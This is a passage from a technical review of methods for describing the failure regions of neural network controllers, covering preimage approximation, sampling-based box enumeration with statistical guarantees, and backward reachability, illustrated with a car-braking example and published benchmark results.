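2. Estimate from random samples how well the polytopes match the preimage. Stop if the match is good enough.
3. Choose the region where the volume of the polytope differs most from that of the true preimage.
4. Cut this region in two, either by halving the range of one input or by separating the states where one neuron is on from those where it is off.
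5. Return to step 1 with the two halves.

The user can stop the loop at any point and still have a valid description. The samples affect which cuts the algorithm makes and how it estimates coverage, but not whether a polytope is correct. With a reported "90 per cent coverage", every described input is therefore proven to belong to the preimage, while the share of the preimage covered is an estimate.

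When PREMAP splits on an input, it tries every input and picks the split that gives the best total volume. Early inner polytopes are often empty, which would give every split a score of zero, so PREMAP uses a smoothed score that measures how close the sampled points come to meeting the conditions. This rule and related changes reduced the average computing time to 49.7 per cent of what the earlier version needed for the same precision.

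In the braking example, choosing each cut by its exact effect on the area leads to the following inner descriptions:

| Cut | Polytopes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 19% |
| Gap at 10 | 2 | 43% |
| Speed at 7.5, for gaps below 10 | 2 | 68% |
| Gap at 15, for gaps above 10 | 3 | 77% |

The second cut doesn't add a polytope because the half with speeds below 7.5 contains no failures.

Splitting on a neuron works much better here. The original PREMAP picks the neuron that divides the samples most evenly, here the first. The lower bound on s becomes v − 10 where that neuron is on and 2v − 8 − d where it is off. These are the exact conditions from the previous calculation, so a single split yields the whole failure region as two polytopes. The split removes the first neuron's relaxation error, and the line with α = 1 is already exact for the second neuron wherever the car fails.

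Real networks need more than one split. Zhang and colleagues recommend splitting on inputs for controllers with few inputs and on neurons for those with many, since halving each of d inputs once creates 2ᵈ regions. In deeper layers, the surface where a neuron switches can bend, so PREMAP also has to enclose it between affine bounds.

### What the 2025 version gained

*Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version called PREMAP2. The main change is that it chooses which neuron to split by combining four measures of how loose a neuron's relaxation is, rather than by looking for an even division. One measure is the height of the upper line at h = 0, where the true output is zero. In the braking example this is 8.7 for the first neuron and 3.7 for the second, so this measure also picks the first. PREMAP2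 also draws new samples when a region has too few, and skips the slow optimisation when the samples suggest that it can settle a region without it. When Björklund and colleagues switched off the changes one at a time on image networks, they found that the new way of choosing neurons helped most.

They compared the two versions on five small controllers, using only neuron splits, with a limit of ten minutes. The target coverage was 90 per cent for the first two tasks and 75 per cent for the others. The figures below are for under-approximations and are averages over ten runs:

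| Task | Coverage, old | Coverage, new | Regions, old | Regions, new | Seconds, old | Seconds, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 91.5% | 100% | 10.5 | 3.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| VCAS | 90.5% | 96.4% | 31.1 | 7.0 | 3.9 | 0.8 |
| Lunar lander | 48.8% | 75.0% | 4,930 | 172 | 600 | 30 |
| Cart-pole | 26.6% | 77.6% | 4,662 | 15.7 | 600 | 21 |
| Dubins rejoin | 0% | 46.5% | 3,725 | 1,421 | 600 | 596 |

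Cart-pole is the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and Dubins rejoin is an exercise in formation flying. The drop in the number of regions matters more to a reader than the time saved, because a person could go through 16 regions for the cart-pole controller but not 4,662.

The comparison somewhat favors the new version, because the old version could have used input splits, which Björklund and colleagues acknowledge may suit cart-pole and Dubins rejoin better. The output sets were also ordinary actions, such as "push left" or "fire the main engine", within restricted ranges of inputs. The results therefore show how hard it is to describe when a controller takes an action, which may differ from how hard it is to describe its failures.

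Over-approximations were easier to compute. For Dubins rejoin, the new version needed 10 regions and 2 seconds, while the old one needed 1,866 regions and 221 seconds. The target here allowed the described set to be up to 1.25 times as large as the preimage, meaning a purity of at least 80 per cent.

PREMAP2 can also give confidence intervals for its volume estimates. With 2,000 samples per region, the intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

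### Shrinking the set from outside

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix et al., 2023) introduces INVPROP, an algorithm that computes only over-approximations. It gets tighter bounds by using the unsafe condition. A neuron may vary widely over all permitted inputs but much less over those that lead to an unsafe output, and a narrower range allows a tighter relaxation. This in turn tightens the bounds on other neurons, so repeated passes help.

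The braking example shows why. With α = 1 for the first neuron, the upper bound on the overshoot is 7v/15 − 2, so every failing state has a speed above 4.3. For those states, the second neuron's sum ranges from −3.7 to 7 instead of −8 to 7, which lowers its upper line. A second pass with the new line raises the speed limit to 7.3, and a third raises it to 9.5. Above that speed the second neuron is always on, and the fourth pass raises the limit to exactly 10.

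Four passes proved, without any splitting, that every failure satisfies "speed above 10". A further bound with α = 0 for the first neuron gives d < 2v − 8, and the two conditions together describe the failure region exactly. This is possible only because the region is a single polytope. If the region had a notch, the algorithm would also have to split the inputs.

Kotha and colleagues used INVPROP to find safe control regions for a physical system and to detect inputs unlike the training data. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* reports that, in certain settings, the over-approximations were more than 2,500 times tighter than those of earlier work and the computation was 2.5 times faster on the same hardware. The paper also describes the method's limitations. With many inputs, it works best for boxes and would handle complicated shapes poorly. The computation needed to refine every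 layer grows with the square of the network's depth, and the branching strategy may not scale to many inputs.

An over-approximation of the unsafe set alone can prove that an input is safe, but not that it is unsafe. Björklund and colleagues illustrate this with the detection of unusual inputs. INVPROP separates certified outliers from inputs that are probably normal. By adding an under-approximation, PREMAP2 could also certify some inputs as normal, leaving only those between the two approximations undecided. A description of failures could similarly separate proven failures, proven safe states and an undecided border.

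Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2025), in *Out of the Shadows*, shrink the input set with zonotopes. A zonotope is the projection, or shadow, of a higher-dimensional cube. Each of its points is a fixed centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by a factor between −1 and 1. Each network layer changes the centre and directions and adds new factors for the relaxation errors, but the original factors still describe the input. The method can therefore rewrite a condition on the output as a condition on the input's factors.

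In the worked example, the input set is a square of points x₁ = β₁/√2 and x₂ = β₂/√2, with β₁ and β₂ between −1 and 1. After one layer, the first output is 1 + β₁/2 − β₂/2. If values of 1.5 or more are unsafe, the unsafe inputs must satisfy β₁ − β₂ ≥ 1, so x₁ − x₂ is at least about 0.71. This condition rules out seven-eighths of the square. Relaxation errors don't affect the first output here. Where they do affect an output, the method loosens the condition by the largest possible error so that the condition never excludes an unsafe input.

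The algorithm then passes the smaller set through the network again. The errors are usually smaller this time, so the algorithm can remove more of the set. In one illustration, nothing unsafe remained after the fourth round, which proved the network safe for the whole original set.

Koller and colleagues built this method to speed up verification. It is relevant here because each intermediate set is a proved over-approximation of the unsafe inputs. Their program stops when it finds a counterexample, so it would need to continue past that point to describe a failure region. Like PREMAP's polytopes, these sets don't require ReLUs; the method also handles sigmoid and tanh networks.

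### Looking for simple formulas

The methods so far try to match the volume of the preimage and accept whatever formula results. Dathathri, Gao and Murray (2019), in *Inverse Abstraction of Neural Networks Using Symbolic Interpolation*, look for a simple formula from the start. They use interpolants, a tool from logic and software verification. An interpolant of two contradictory statements A and B is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B, and uses only variables that appear in both.

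Here A is the condition that a layer's values lead to an unsafe output, and B lists the values that a sample of safe inputs produces at that layer. The interpolant must include everything that leads to an unsafe output and exclude all the sampled safe points. Within these limits it can take any shape, and the algorithm searches for a simple one. The algorithm first finds an interpolant at the last layer, then uses it as the target for the layer before, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs.

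Suppose the sampled safe states in the braking example are d = 5, v = 7 and d = 18, v = 11. The single inequality 4v − d > 28 includes every failure and excludes both samples. It holds when the speed is above 7 plus a quarter of the gap, and its purity is 76 per cent. The boundary only has to separate the failures from the samples, so it doesn't follow the edges of the failure region. More samples may therefore give a tighter formula, but also a longer one.

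Dathathri and colleagues tested this on a cart-pole controller with two hidden layers, whose four inputs are the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular speed. For each of the actions "left" and "right", the over-approximation was two linear inequalities joined by "or". It took less than five minutes to compute. Negating the formula for one action gives an under-approximation for the other, with two inequalities joined by "and". A controller based on one of these formulas balanced the pole with a perfect score.

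This is the basis for their claim to extract simple control laws, and two inequalities are simple. But the score measures whether the formula balances the pole, not whether it agrees with the network in every state. Two controllers can both score perfectly and still react differently in states they rarely reach, and the network may well fail in those states. For describing failures, the proof that the formula contains the whole preimage matters more than the score, and the user still has to measure the formula's purity.

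Running time is the other difficulty. On a two-dimensional test problem, it grew almost linearly with the number of layers but exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. The largest networks in that test had 20 neurons per layer, compared with 50 in ACAS Xu.

### What a list of polytopes tells a reader

A computer can test whether a state belongs to a union of polytopes, or search the union for a failing state near a planned route. Zhang and colleagues use under-approximations to prove statements such as "the network chooses this action on at least 90 per cent of these inputs". A closed-loop analysis can also take the polytopes as targets and trace them back through the system's dynamics.

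The list is much less useful to a person. Eight inequalities, each with four weights and a constant, are needed to state that one of the nine VCAS advisories scores highest. The limits on the four inputs add eight more numbers, so each polytope takes 48. Twelve polytopes take 576, before any simplification and without the conditions that neuron splits add. For the lunar lander, the list has about 172 regions. A reader could plot two-dimensional slices of the regions, as Sotoudeh and Thakur do, but could hardly describe in words what the regions have in common.

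Some details of the predicates come from the method rather than the network, and a reader who looked for physical meaning in them would be misled. In the braking example, the second cut leaves the condition 36v − d > 365 for gaps below 10. The actual edge of the failure region there is at a speed of exactly 10, whatever the gap, and the gap d appears in the inequality only because of the relaxation. The cut at a gap of 10 is also artificial, since nothing changes in the controller at that distance.

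Rounding such inequalities in the right direction preserves the proof. For gaps up to 10, any speed above 10.5 satisfies 36v − d > 365. The simpler predicate "speed above 10.5 and gap below 10" is therefore still an under-approximation, and it covers 54 per cent of the failure region instead of 56.

Over-approximations can be rounded outwards to make them easier to read. In Zhang and colleagues' parking example, the task is to find the inputs for which a network chooses the first of four parking lots, which occupies the square where both coordinates are between 0 and 1. Their first over-approximation includes the conditions 12.23x₁ + x₂ ≤ 15.18 and 0.01x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.18. These imply the simpler bounds x₁ ≤ 1.25 and x₂ ≤ 1.18.

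Rounding works well in these cases because one variable dominates each inequality. Where several variables matter about equally, restricting the description to boxes loses much more accuracy. Suppose the failure region is the corner of the input space where the inputs, each scaled from 0 to 1, add up to less than 1. One inequality describes the whole region, but the largest box inside it covers only half of it with two inputs, 9 per cent with four, as in VCAS, and 4 per cent with five, as in ACAS Xu.

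Björklund and colleagues' results show a similar drawback in practice. They compared PREMAP2 with ProbSpec, which splits only along the inputs, on a five-input network that predicts whether a person has a high income. PREMAP2 took about 36 seconds to place the share of women predicted to have a high income between 51 and 53 per cent, while ProbSpec could only narrow it to between 46 and 55 per cent in ten minutes. PREMAP2's range is less certain than it looks because it relies on estimated volumes, but its polytopes clearly fitted this network better.

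Polytopes with slanting faces don't always cover more of the failure region than boxes do. In the braking example, the three polytopes from the input splits cover 77 per cent of the region, while the three boxes in the first section cover 90 per cent. The boxes cover more because the person who placed them knew the exact region, whereas the polytopes had to allow for relaxation errors.

Marzari and colleagues use boxes because they consider unions of half-spaces harder to compute and often harder to interpret. They cite learning theory to support this and report no tests with readers. To keep the number of boxes small, they do not prove that every point in a box fails, and instead give a statistical guarantee based on samples.

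## Finding failure boxes by sampling, with statistical guarantees

Sampling avoids the loose bounds that make a proved description cover fewer failing states. A program can draw random states from a candidate box, run the controller on each one, and keep the box only if all of them fail. The box may still contain safe states, but the more samples the program tests, the smaller the share of the box those safe states are likely to fill.

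### How many samples a box needs

Suppose a share p of a box fails. A random state from the box then fails with probability p, and n independent random states all fail with probability pⁿ. If the purity p is below a required level R, this probability is below Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ equal to a small number δ and solving for n gives

n = ln δ / ln R.

For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, the formula gives 1,378.1, so the test needs 1,379 samples. If they all fail, then at least 99.5 per cent of the box fails, with 99.9 per cent confidence.

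Here is how often four boxes from the braking example would pass a test with 10 samples and one with 1,379:

| Box | Purity | Passes 10 samples | Passes 1,379 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed above 10, gap below 12 | 100% | Always | Always |
| Speed above 10, gap below 12.5 | 99.9% | 99% | 25% |
| Speed above 10, gap below 13 | 99.6% | 96% | 0.5% |
| Speed above 10 | 84% | 17% | Practically never |

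A ten-sample test would wrongly pass "speed above 10" as pure about one time in six. The longer test avoids that mistake, but it still passes the second box a quarter of the time, even though that box includes the safe state d = 12.4, v = 10.1, from which the car is still 0.2 metres short of the wall when the second ends. The longer test also rejects the third box almost every time, although its purity of 99.6 per cent is above the required level, because a single safe sample is enough to reject a box.

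The number of samples depends only on R and δ, so a network with 30 inputs needs no more samples than one with two, and the activation function makes no difference. The underlying result, which the statistician Wilks published in 1942, holds for any distribution of outputs. Halving the permitted share of safe states roughly doubles the number of samples. Reducing δ from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it, to 2,757.

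The 99.9 per cent figure describes the test, not any particular box that passes it. A box with a purity below 99.5 per cent passes less than once in a thousand attempts, so a program that tests thousands of such boxes is likely to accept a few. The guarantee also applies only to the distribution that the samples come from. Uniform samples measure purity by volume, whereas samples from recorded flights would measure it over the states that aircraft enter in practice.

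### ε-ProVe: one tree of cuts

The test needs candidate boxes. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, find them by cutting up the input space. Their algorithm, ε-ProVe, works as follows:

1. Add a final calculation that combines the network's outputs into one number, which is negative exactly when the input violates the property.
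2. Start with the whole permitted range of inputs as one box.
3. Draw n samples from the box. If all the results are negative, list it as a failure box. If none are, list it as a safe box.
4. If the results are mixed, cut the box in two and repeat step 3 for each part.
5. Stop when no mixed boxes remain or when they reach a minimum size ε. Leave any remaining mixed boxes out of both lists.

In the braking example, a cut at a speed of 10 separates a safe box from a mixed one. Cutting the mixed box at a gap of 12 then gives "speed above 10, gap below 12", the pure box from the first section. A few more cuts add the other two boxes from that section and raise coverage from 71 to 90 per cent. After that, the cuts only follow the slanting edge more closely. Each further round halves the uncovered part but needs nearly twice as many boxes: 5 for 95 per cent, 9 for 98 and 17 for 99.

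The number of boxes grows faster when there are more inputs. If a boundary slants in all N inputs, halving the part the boxes miss can multiply the number of boxes by about 2ᴺ⁻¹. This factor is 2 for the two inputs in the braking example and 128 for eight inputs.

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues mainly used ε-ProVe to list safe boxes, although the same algorithm also lists failures. For one ACAS Xu network and one standard property, it found 2,462 safe boxes in 27 seconds. They cover 97.47 per cent of the permitted inputs, compared with the 99.25 per cent estimated to be safe from a million random samples.

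This is a poor description of the failures, although it looks like a close match. Only 0.75 per cent of the inputs violate the property, but 2.53 per cent lie outside the safe boxes, so at least 70 per cent of the inputs outside the boxes are safe. The purity guarantee is also weak here, because it allows 0.5 per cent of each safe box to fail, which could add up to about two-thirds of all the failures.

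The actual errors may be much smaller than the guarantee allows. Marzari and colleagues used an exact tool to check all 252 safe boxes for a small network with two inputs. Only two boxes contained violations, which filled less than 0.05 per cent of each. An exact count for the same network took 210 minutes, whereas ε-ProVe took 0.3 seconds.

The length of the description also depends on how the algorithm chooses its cuts. For the ACAS Xu network above, choosing an input at random and cutting at the mean of its safe samples produced 31,515 boxes. Always cutting the widest input at this mean produced 1,613. Marzari and colleagues preferred a third rule, which chooses the cut that best separates safe from violating samples. It took 27 seconds instead of 39 but produced 2,462 boxes, a longer list for a person to read.

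### RF-ProVe: many shallow trees

A single tree fragments the failure region because its boxes can't overlap. RF-ProVe, the method that Marzari and colleagues introduced later, collects boxes from many small trees instead. It borrows from random forests, which are collections of decision trees that each learn from a different random resample of the data. An ordinary random forest makes predictions by letting its trees vote. RF-ProVe skips the vote and takes boxes directly from the individual trees:

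1. Draw 20,000 random inputs, run the network on each, and label each one by whether it has the chosen output property.
2. Train a forest of decision trees, each with at most five cuts between its root and any leaf.
3. Take one tree and keep each leaf that contains only training inputs with the property. Every cut involves one variable, so each leaf is a box.
4. Accept a leaf immediately if it contains at least 1,379 of the training inputs. Otherwise, draw 1,379 new inputs inside it and accept it only if they all have the property.
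5. Remove boxes that lie wholly inside others, and use 10,000 new samples to estimate coverage. Stop if it has reached the target. Otherwise, go on to the next tree.

Overlapping boxes can be much easier to read. In the braking example, one tree could produce "speed above 10 and gap below 12", another "speed above 12 and gap below 16", and a third "speed above 14". Together they cover 90 per cent of the failure region and use five conditions. A single tree needs three boxes that don't overlap to cover the same set, and one of them is "speed from 12 to 14 and gap from 12 to 16". These boxes use eight conditions, three of which only prevent overlap.

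The limit of five cuts also keeps the description of each box short. Even for a controller with eight inputs, a box adds at most five thresholds to the permitted ranges, so it leaves several inputs unrestricted or bounds them on only one side.

### The published comparison

Marzari and colleagues tested RF-ProVe on four controllers that Zhang and colleagues had used for PREMAP. They aimed for 90 per cent coverage on VCAS and Dubins rejoin and 75 per cent on the other two, and averaged the results over three runs. "Exact" is Matoba and Fleuret's method, which works backwards through the layers.

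| Task | Method | Pieces | Coverage | Error | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCAS | Exact | 131 | 100% | 0% | 6,352 |
| VCAS | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0% | 12.8 |
| VCAS | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 |
| VCAS | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 |
| Cart-pole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0% | 32.4 |
| Cart-pole | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 |
| Cart-pole | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 |
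| Lunar lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0% | 85.4 |
| Lunar lander | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12.2 |
| Lunar lander | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 |
| Dubins rejoin | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 |
| Dubins rejoin | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 |
| Dubins rejoin | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 |

RF-ProVe always used the fewest pieces, tying with PREMAP on VCAS. Its advantage was greatest on Dubins rejoin, where neither of the other two methods reached the target. ε-ProVe ran into memory problems there. PREMAP may have reached a limit on its number of splits, since Zhang and colleagues used a limit of 1,000 rounds in their own tests.

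RF-ProVe's advantage in readability is larger than its advantage in number of pieces. PREMAP and the exact method produce polytopes with slanting sides, although Marzari and colleagues describe all the methods as producing boxes. For Dubins rejoin, a PREMAP polytope has six inequalities in eight variables plus the limits on each variable, or 70 numbers before simplification. The whole PREMAP description therefore contains about 70,000 numbers, while RF-ProVe's 136 boxes contain at most 680 thresholds. That is still too many to take in, but a person could read any one of the boxes.

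The comparison leaves out PREMAP2. In Björklund and colleagues' tests, PREMAP2 needed fewer regions than RF-ProVe for VCAS and cart-pole, and it provided a proof for every region. The permitted input ranges may have differed, so these figures don't show which method is more compact.

As in the PREMAP2 tests, the target sets are defined by ordinary actions, not failures. For VCAS, the target is that "clear of conflict" scores highest, which Zhang and colleagues treat elsewhere as the correct advisory for aircraft that are moving apart. For Dubins rejoin, the target is that the controller picks the first of four settings for both rudder and throttle. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) nevertheless reprints the results as coverage of the "unsafe preimage".

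This matters because failures are usually much rarer than common actions. If 0.75 per cent of inputs fail, as in the ACAS Xu example, a training set of 20,000 would contain about 150 failures, and the trees would have far less to learn from than they did in these tests.

The value of the resampling step is clearer. Marzari and colleagues also ran RF-ProVe without it, accepting every leaf that looked pure on the training data:

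| Task | Boxes without resampling | Error without | Boxes with resampling | Error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 19 | 0.39% | 22 | 0.3% |
| Lunar lander | 190 | 3.54% | 42 | 0.3% |
| Dubins rejoin | 308 | 3.43% | 136 | 0.3% |

Resampling cut the error more than tenfold on the two harder tasks but made little difference on cart-pole. It also shortened the lists for the harder tasks, probably by removing small leaves that looked pure only because they held few training inputs. Runs with resampling took 1.7 to 3 times as long.

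### Gaps in the purity guarantee

The formula for n applies to a single box that the program chooses before drawing the samples. RF-ProVe departs from these conditions in three ways.

RF-ProVe takes 1,379 samples per box, however many boxes it tests. ε-ProVe increases the number of samples to account for testing many boxes. For 99.9 per cent confidence in all of up to 10,000 boxes at once, it needs about 3,200 samples per box, and Marzari and colleagues used 3,500. With 2,000 trees and up to 16 candidate boxes per tree, RF-ProVe would need about 3,450 for the same joint confidence. Using fewer does little practical harm, because a box with a purity of 99 per cent passes the 1,379-sample test only about once in a million attempts. Any boxes that pass with a purity below 99.5 per cent are likely to be just below it.

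Overlap causes a different problem, because the union of overlapping boxes can be less pure than any one of them. Suppose ten boxes share the same failing core, and each adds its own sliver of safe states making up 0.5 per cent of its volume. The union contains the core once and all ten slivers, so 4.8 per cent of it is safe. The proof for RF-ProVe uses the sum of the boxes' volumes as the volume of their union, which is correct only if they don't overlap.

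Some leaves also pass the purity check on their training inputs alone. Training set each leaf's edges to exclude inputs without the property, so finding none of them inside is not independent evidence that the leaf is pure. This shortcut applies to leaves that hold about 7 per cent or more of the input space, which also add the most coverage.

In the braking example, the resulting error would be tiny. With 20,000 samples, a tree could move the edge of "gap below 12" outwards until it met the first safe sample, typically at about 12.2 metres, and the purity would still be 99.98 per cent. The bias could be larger with more inputs, because there would be more edges to adjust and fewer samples near each one. Drawing 1,379 new samples for every leaf would remove the problem with little extra computation.

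The measured errors of 0.06 to 0.3 per cent are below the permitted 0.5 per cent, so these gaps did no visible harm in the published tests. But an engineer who needs the stated guarantee would have to correct all three.

### Why the coverage guarantee says little about the results

The coverage theorem for RF-ProVe divides the range of each input into cells. With trees of depth D, each cell is 2⁻ᴰ of the range, so a depth of 5 gives 32 cells per input. The theorem assumes that the region to be described is a union of boxes whose sides are all at least k cells long. It then guarantees a coverage of at least

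((k − 2)/k)ᴺ

for N inputs. The 2 allows for the loss of up to one cell at each end of a side, where the edge of the box falls between grid lines. This loss occurs in every dimension, so the guarantee shrinks quickly:

| Shortest side of the true boxes | 2 inputs | 4 inputs | 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cells | 11% | 1.2% | 0.015% |
| 10 cells | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 32 cells (the full range) | 88% | 77% | 60% |

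At a depth of 5, the theorem could not guarantee the 90 per cent coverage measured for Dubins rejoin even if the region filled the whole input space. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a region with a slanted edge, such as the one in the braking example.

The theorem requires far more training data than the experiments used. The expected number of samples in each grid cell must exceed n, so the total must exceed n divided by the volume of a cell. With n = 1,379 and 32 cells per input, the total must exceed about 1.4 million samples for two inputs, 1.4 billion for four and 1.5 × 10¹⁵ for eight. Marzari and colleagues used 20,000, a number they chose by experiment. Their proof also assumes that every leaf is pure, but five cuts often leave mixed leaves, which the program discards.

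ε-ProVe's coverage theorem has a similar limitation. It requires the smallest permitted box to fill more than a share 1 − R of the input space, because sampling could miss a smaller pocket. For five inputs and R = 0.995, each side of this box must exceed a third of the input's range. But the theorem also needs the true region to consist of boxes with sides at least three times as long, which would not fit into the range at all.

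The reported coverage is therefore an estimate from the 10,000 test samples. The estimate is good evidence when the failure region is large. But if only 0.75 per cent of inputs fail, about 75 of those samples fail, and a coverage estimate of 90 per cent has a margin of error of roughly 7 percentage points either way.

Marzari and colleagues also tried RF-ProVe on synthetic data with 2 to 30 inputs, allowing an error of up to 5 per cent. Coverage stayed above 75 per cent, and the number of boxes grew only about logarithmically with the number of inputs. This is encouraging for regions that depend mainly on a few variables, but it can't hold for every shape. When a region slants across all the inputs, as in the corner example in the previous section, even the largest box inside it covers a share that shrinks rapidly as the number of inputs grows.

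### Using the boxes in guards and training

*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) uses failure boxes to build a runtime guard. The researchers record the states in which an agent collides during training, define a neighbourhood around each one by hand, and search it for boxes of unsafe states. The guard keeps the agent out of these boxes, but it has no information about dangers far from the collisions recorded in training.

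*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses such boxes as a source of training data for a neural network that serves as a safety certificate. The network gives each state a number, and the states with numbers of zero or below form the certified set, from which the system is meant to be able to stay safe. The certificate is correct if no state in this set is a failure and the backup controller's next action from each state leads to another state in the set. A run that starts in the set then never leaves it.

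The certificate fails at any state where its value is zero or below but one of the conditions doesn't hold. An earlier training method looks for such states with an attack that starts from a point and follows the network's gradients to a nearby violation. When the attack finds none, an exact verifier checks the certificate, and this check can be slow. If the attack missed a violation elsewhere, the verifier finds it and training has to resume.

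Clement and colleagues replace the attack with a search based on RF-ProVe. They label random states by whether they violate a condition, train randomised trees on them, and extract boxes that together cover most of the violations. They then sample states from the boxes, check each one, and train the certificate on the confirmed violations. Purity matters less here than in a description, because safe states in a box only waste samples. Missing a violation is worse, because the certificate is not corrected there until the verifier finds the problem.

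They compared the two methods on five systems, with three random starting points each and a time limit of 150 minutes. The percentages give the share of truly safe states that the final certificate includes:

| System | State variables | Certified, attack | Certified, boxes | Seconds, attack | Seconds, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 | 108 |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 | 1,287 |
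| Model racing car | 4 | None | 61.6% | Timed out | 1,729 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 | 1,970 |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 | 1,732 |

The boxes saved time on every system, but the size of the saving is uncertain. For the robot arm, the attack's running time had a standard deviation of 10,340 seconds, which is more than its average. The certified sets were much larger only for the robot arm and the car, and were slightly smaller for cart-pole. Clement and colleagues attribute the cart-pole result to the system's curved failure boundary, which boxes approximate only coarsely.

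Training with the boxes took fewer rounds than training with random sampling alone. The pendulum needed an average of 1,563 rounds with states from the boxes and 1,934 with states drawn uniformly from the whole space. The robot arm reached a verified certificate after about 2,129 rounds with the boxes, but random sampling hadn't produced one after 5,000. With six variables, the boxes evidently lead the search to violations that uniform sampling rarely finds.

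Clement and colleagues then used the racing car's certificate as a runtime guard. Whenever the main controller's next action would take the car outside the certified set, the guard switched to the backup controller. In five simulated runs with random obstacles, the main controller crashed every time and the backup controller crashed four times, while the guarded car completed all five. The guard intervened in an average of 58 per cent of steps. A real one-tenth-scale car also avoided six obstacles on a track it had not driven before. These runs test the guard more than the boxes, since the attack-based method produced no certificate to compare with. The formal proof also covers only a simplified model of the car, in which the free space on either side never changes.

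## Starting states that lead to failure over many steps

The descriptions in the last two sections mostly concern a single decision, so they leave out states where the controller's first action causes no immediate failure but makes a later one unavoidable. In the braking example, a car that starts at d = 15 and v = 9.5 is still 4 metres from the wall after one second, but the second neuron has raised its speed to 11. In the next second the controller cuts the speed to 5, and the car ends up 1 metre past the wall.

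To know where the car can safely start, an engineer needs the failure region of the closed loop.

### Two seconds of braking

Let d′ and v′ be the gap and speed after one second. The one-second predicate applies to this new state as it did to the old one, so the car crashes in the next second if v′ > 10 and d′ < 2v′ − 8. Within each activation pattern, d′ and v′ are affine functions of the starting state. Substituting them gives a condition on d and v:

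- If the second neuron is off, v′ is at most 8 and the car doesn't crash.
- If only the second neuron is on, v′ = 2v − 8, which is above 10 when v is above 9.
- If both neurons are on, v′ = v + d − 10, which is above 10 when d + v is above 20.

Whenever v′ is above 10, the new gap also turns out to be short enough for a crash. This gives four failing paths:

| Crash in | Neurons on in the first second | Neurons on in the next second | Starting states | Share of domain |
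|---|---|---|---|---|
| First second | Both | – | v > 10 and d < v + 2 | 24.2% |
| First second | Second only | – | v + 2 ≤ d < 2v − 8 | 3.8% |
| Next second | Second only | Both | v > 9, d ≥ v + 2 and d ≥ 2v − 8 | 8.2% |
| Next second | Both | Both | v ≤ 10, d < v + 2 and d + v > 20 | 0.3% |

The four pieces join into one short predicate:

v > 10, or v > 9 and d + v > 20.

The failure region over two seconds covers 36.5 per cent of the domain, compared with 28 per cent over one second. "Speed above 10" also describes the longer-horizon region better. Every state that satisfies it fails within two seconds, whereas its purity over one second was only 84 per cent, and it covers 91 per cent of the two-second failure region.

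A third second adds nothing. The new gap is the old gap minus the new speed, so d′ + v′ equals d, which is at most 20. After the first second, the car can therefore meet the predicate only by having a speed above 10, and the calculation has already found every state that leads to such a speed. A car that starts outside the region stays outside it, so the predicate describes runs of any length. (From some states the formula makes the car reverse, which also keeps it off the wall.)

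Larger systems rarely give such a simple result, because the number of possible paths multiplies with every step. Over two seconds of braking, there are 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of activation patterns, nine of which can occur for a car that survives the first second. Over ten seconds, there are 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million.

### States that may fail and states that must

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and finds the states that lead to them in one step, then the states that lead to those, and so on. Each step involves bounding the network's preimage, but the calculation also has to include the physics of the controlled system.

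The physics is usually uncertain. Suppose the road surface can raise or lower the car's new speed by up to 0.5 metres per second. Some states now lead to a crash in the first second whatever the road does, while others do so only on a bad surface:

| Set | Predicate | Share of domain |
|---|---|---|
| Must crash | v > 10.5 and d < 2v − 8.5 | 25% |
| May crash | v > 9.5 and d < 2v − 7.5 | 31% |

A car at d = 5 and v = 10.2 belongs only to the second set. Without the disturbance, both sets would equal the original 28 per cent.

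Computing either set exactly is usually too hard, so algorithms compute an inner approximation of the must set and an outer approximation of the may set. The inner approximation contains only states that certainly fail. The outer approximation contains every state that could fail, so any state outside it is safe for the steps analysed. States in the outer approximation but not the inner one remain undecided.

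In the two-second braking example without the disturbance, "speed above 10" is an inner approximation and "speed above 9" is an outer one with a purity of 91 per cent, and both are simple enough for a driver to remember.

### FaBRIC: one box from each side

Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, compute both approximations as boxes, for ReLU controllers of systems with non-linear physics. Their outer algorithm works as follows:

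1. Enclose each non-linear formula in the physics between piecewise linear bounds.
2. Write the network as linear conditions, with a variable that is 0 or 1 for each neuron's state.
3. Find the smallest and largest value that each state variable can have if the next state is unsafe. These limits form a box.
4. Repeat with this box as the permitted range. A smaller range allows tighter bounds on the physics, which can shrink the box further.

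The algorithm stops when a round shrinks the box by less than a chosen amount, or after a set number of rounds. For the one-second braking failures, the result would be "speed above 10", since failures occur at every gap from 0 to 20 metres.

The simplest way to handle several steps is to use each box as the target for the step before. But every box includes some states that don't lead to the target, and these errors accumulate. The algorithm can instead put several steps into one optimisation problem, which gives tighter limits but takes more computation.

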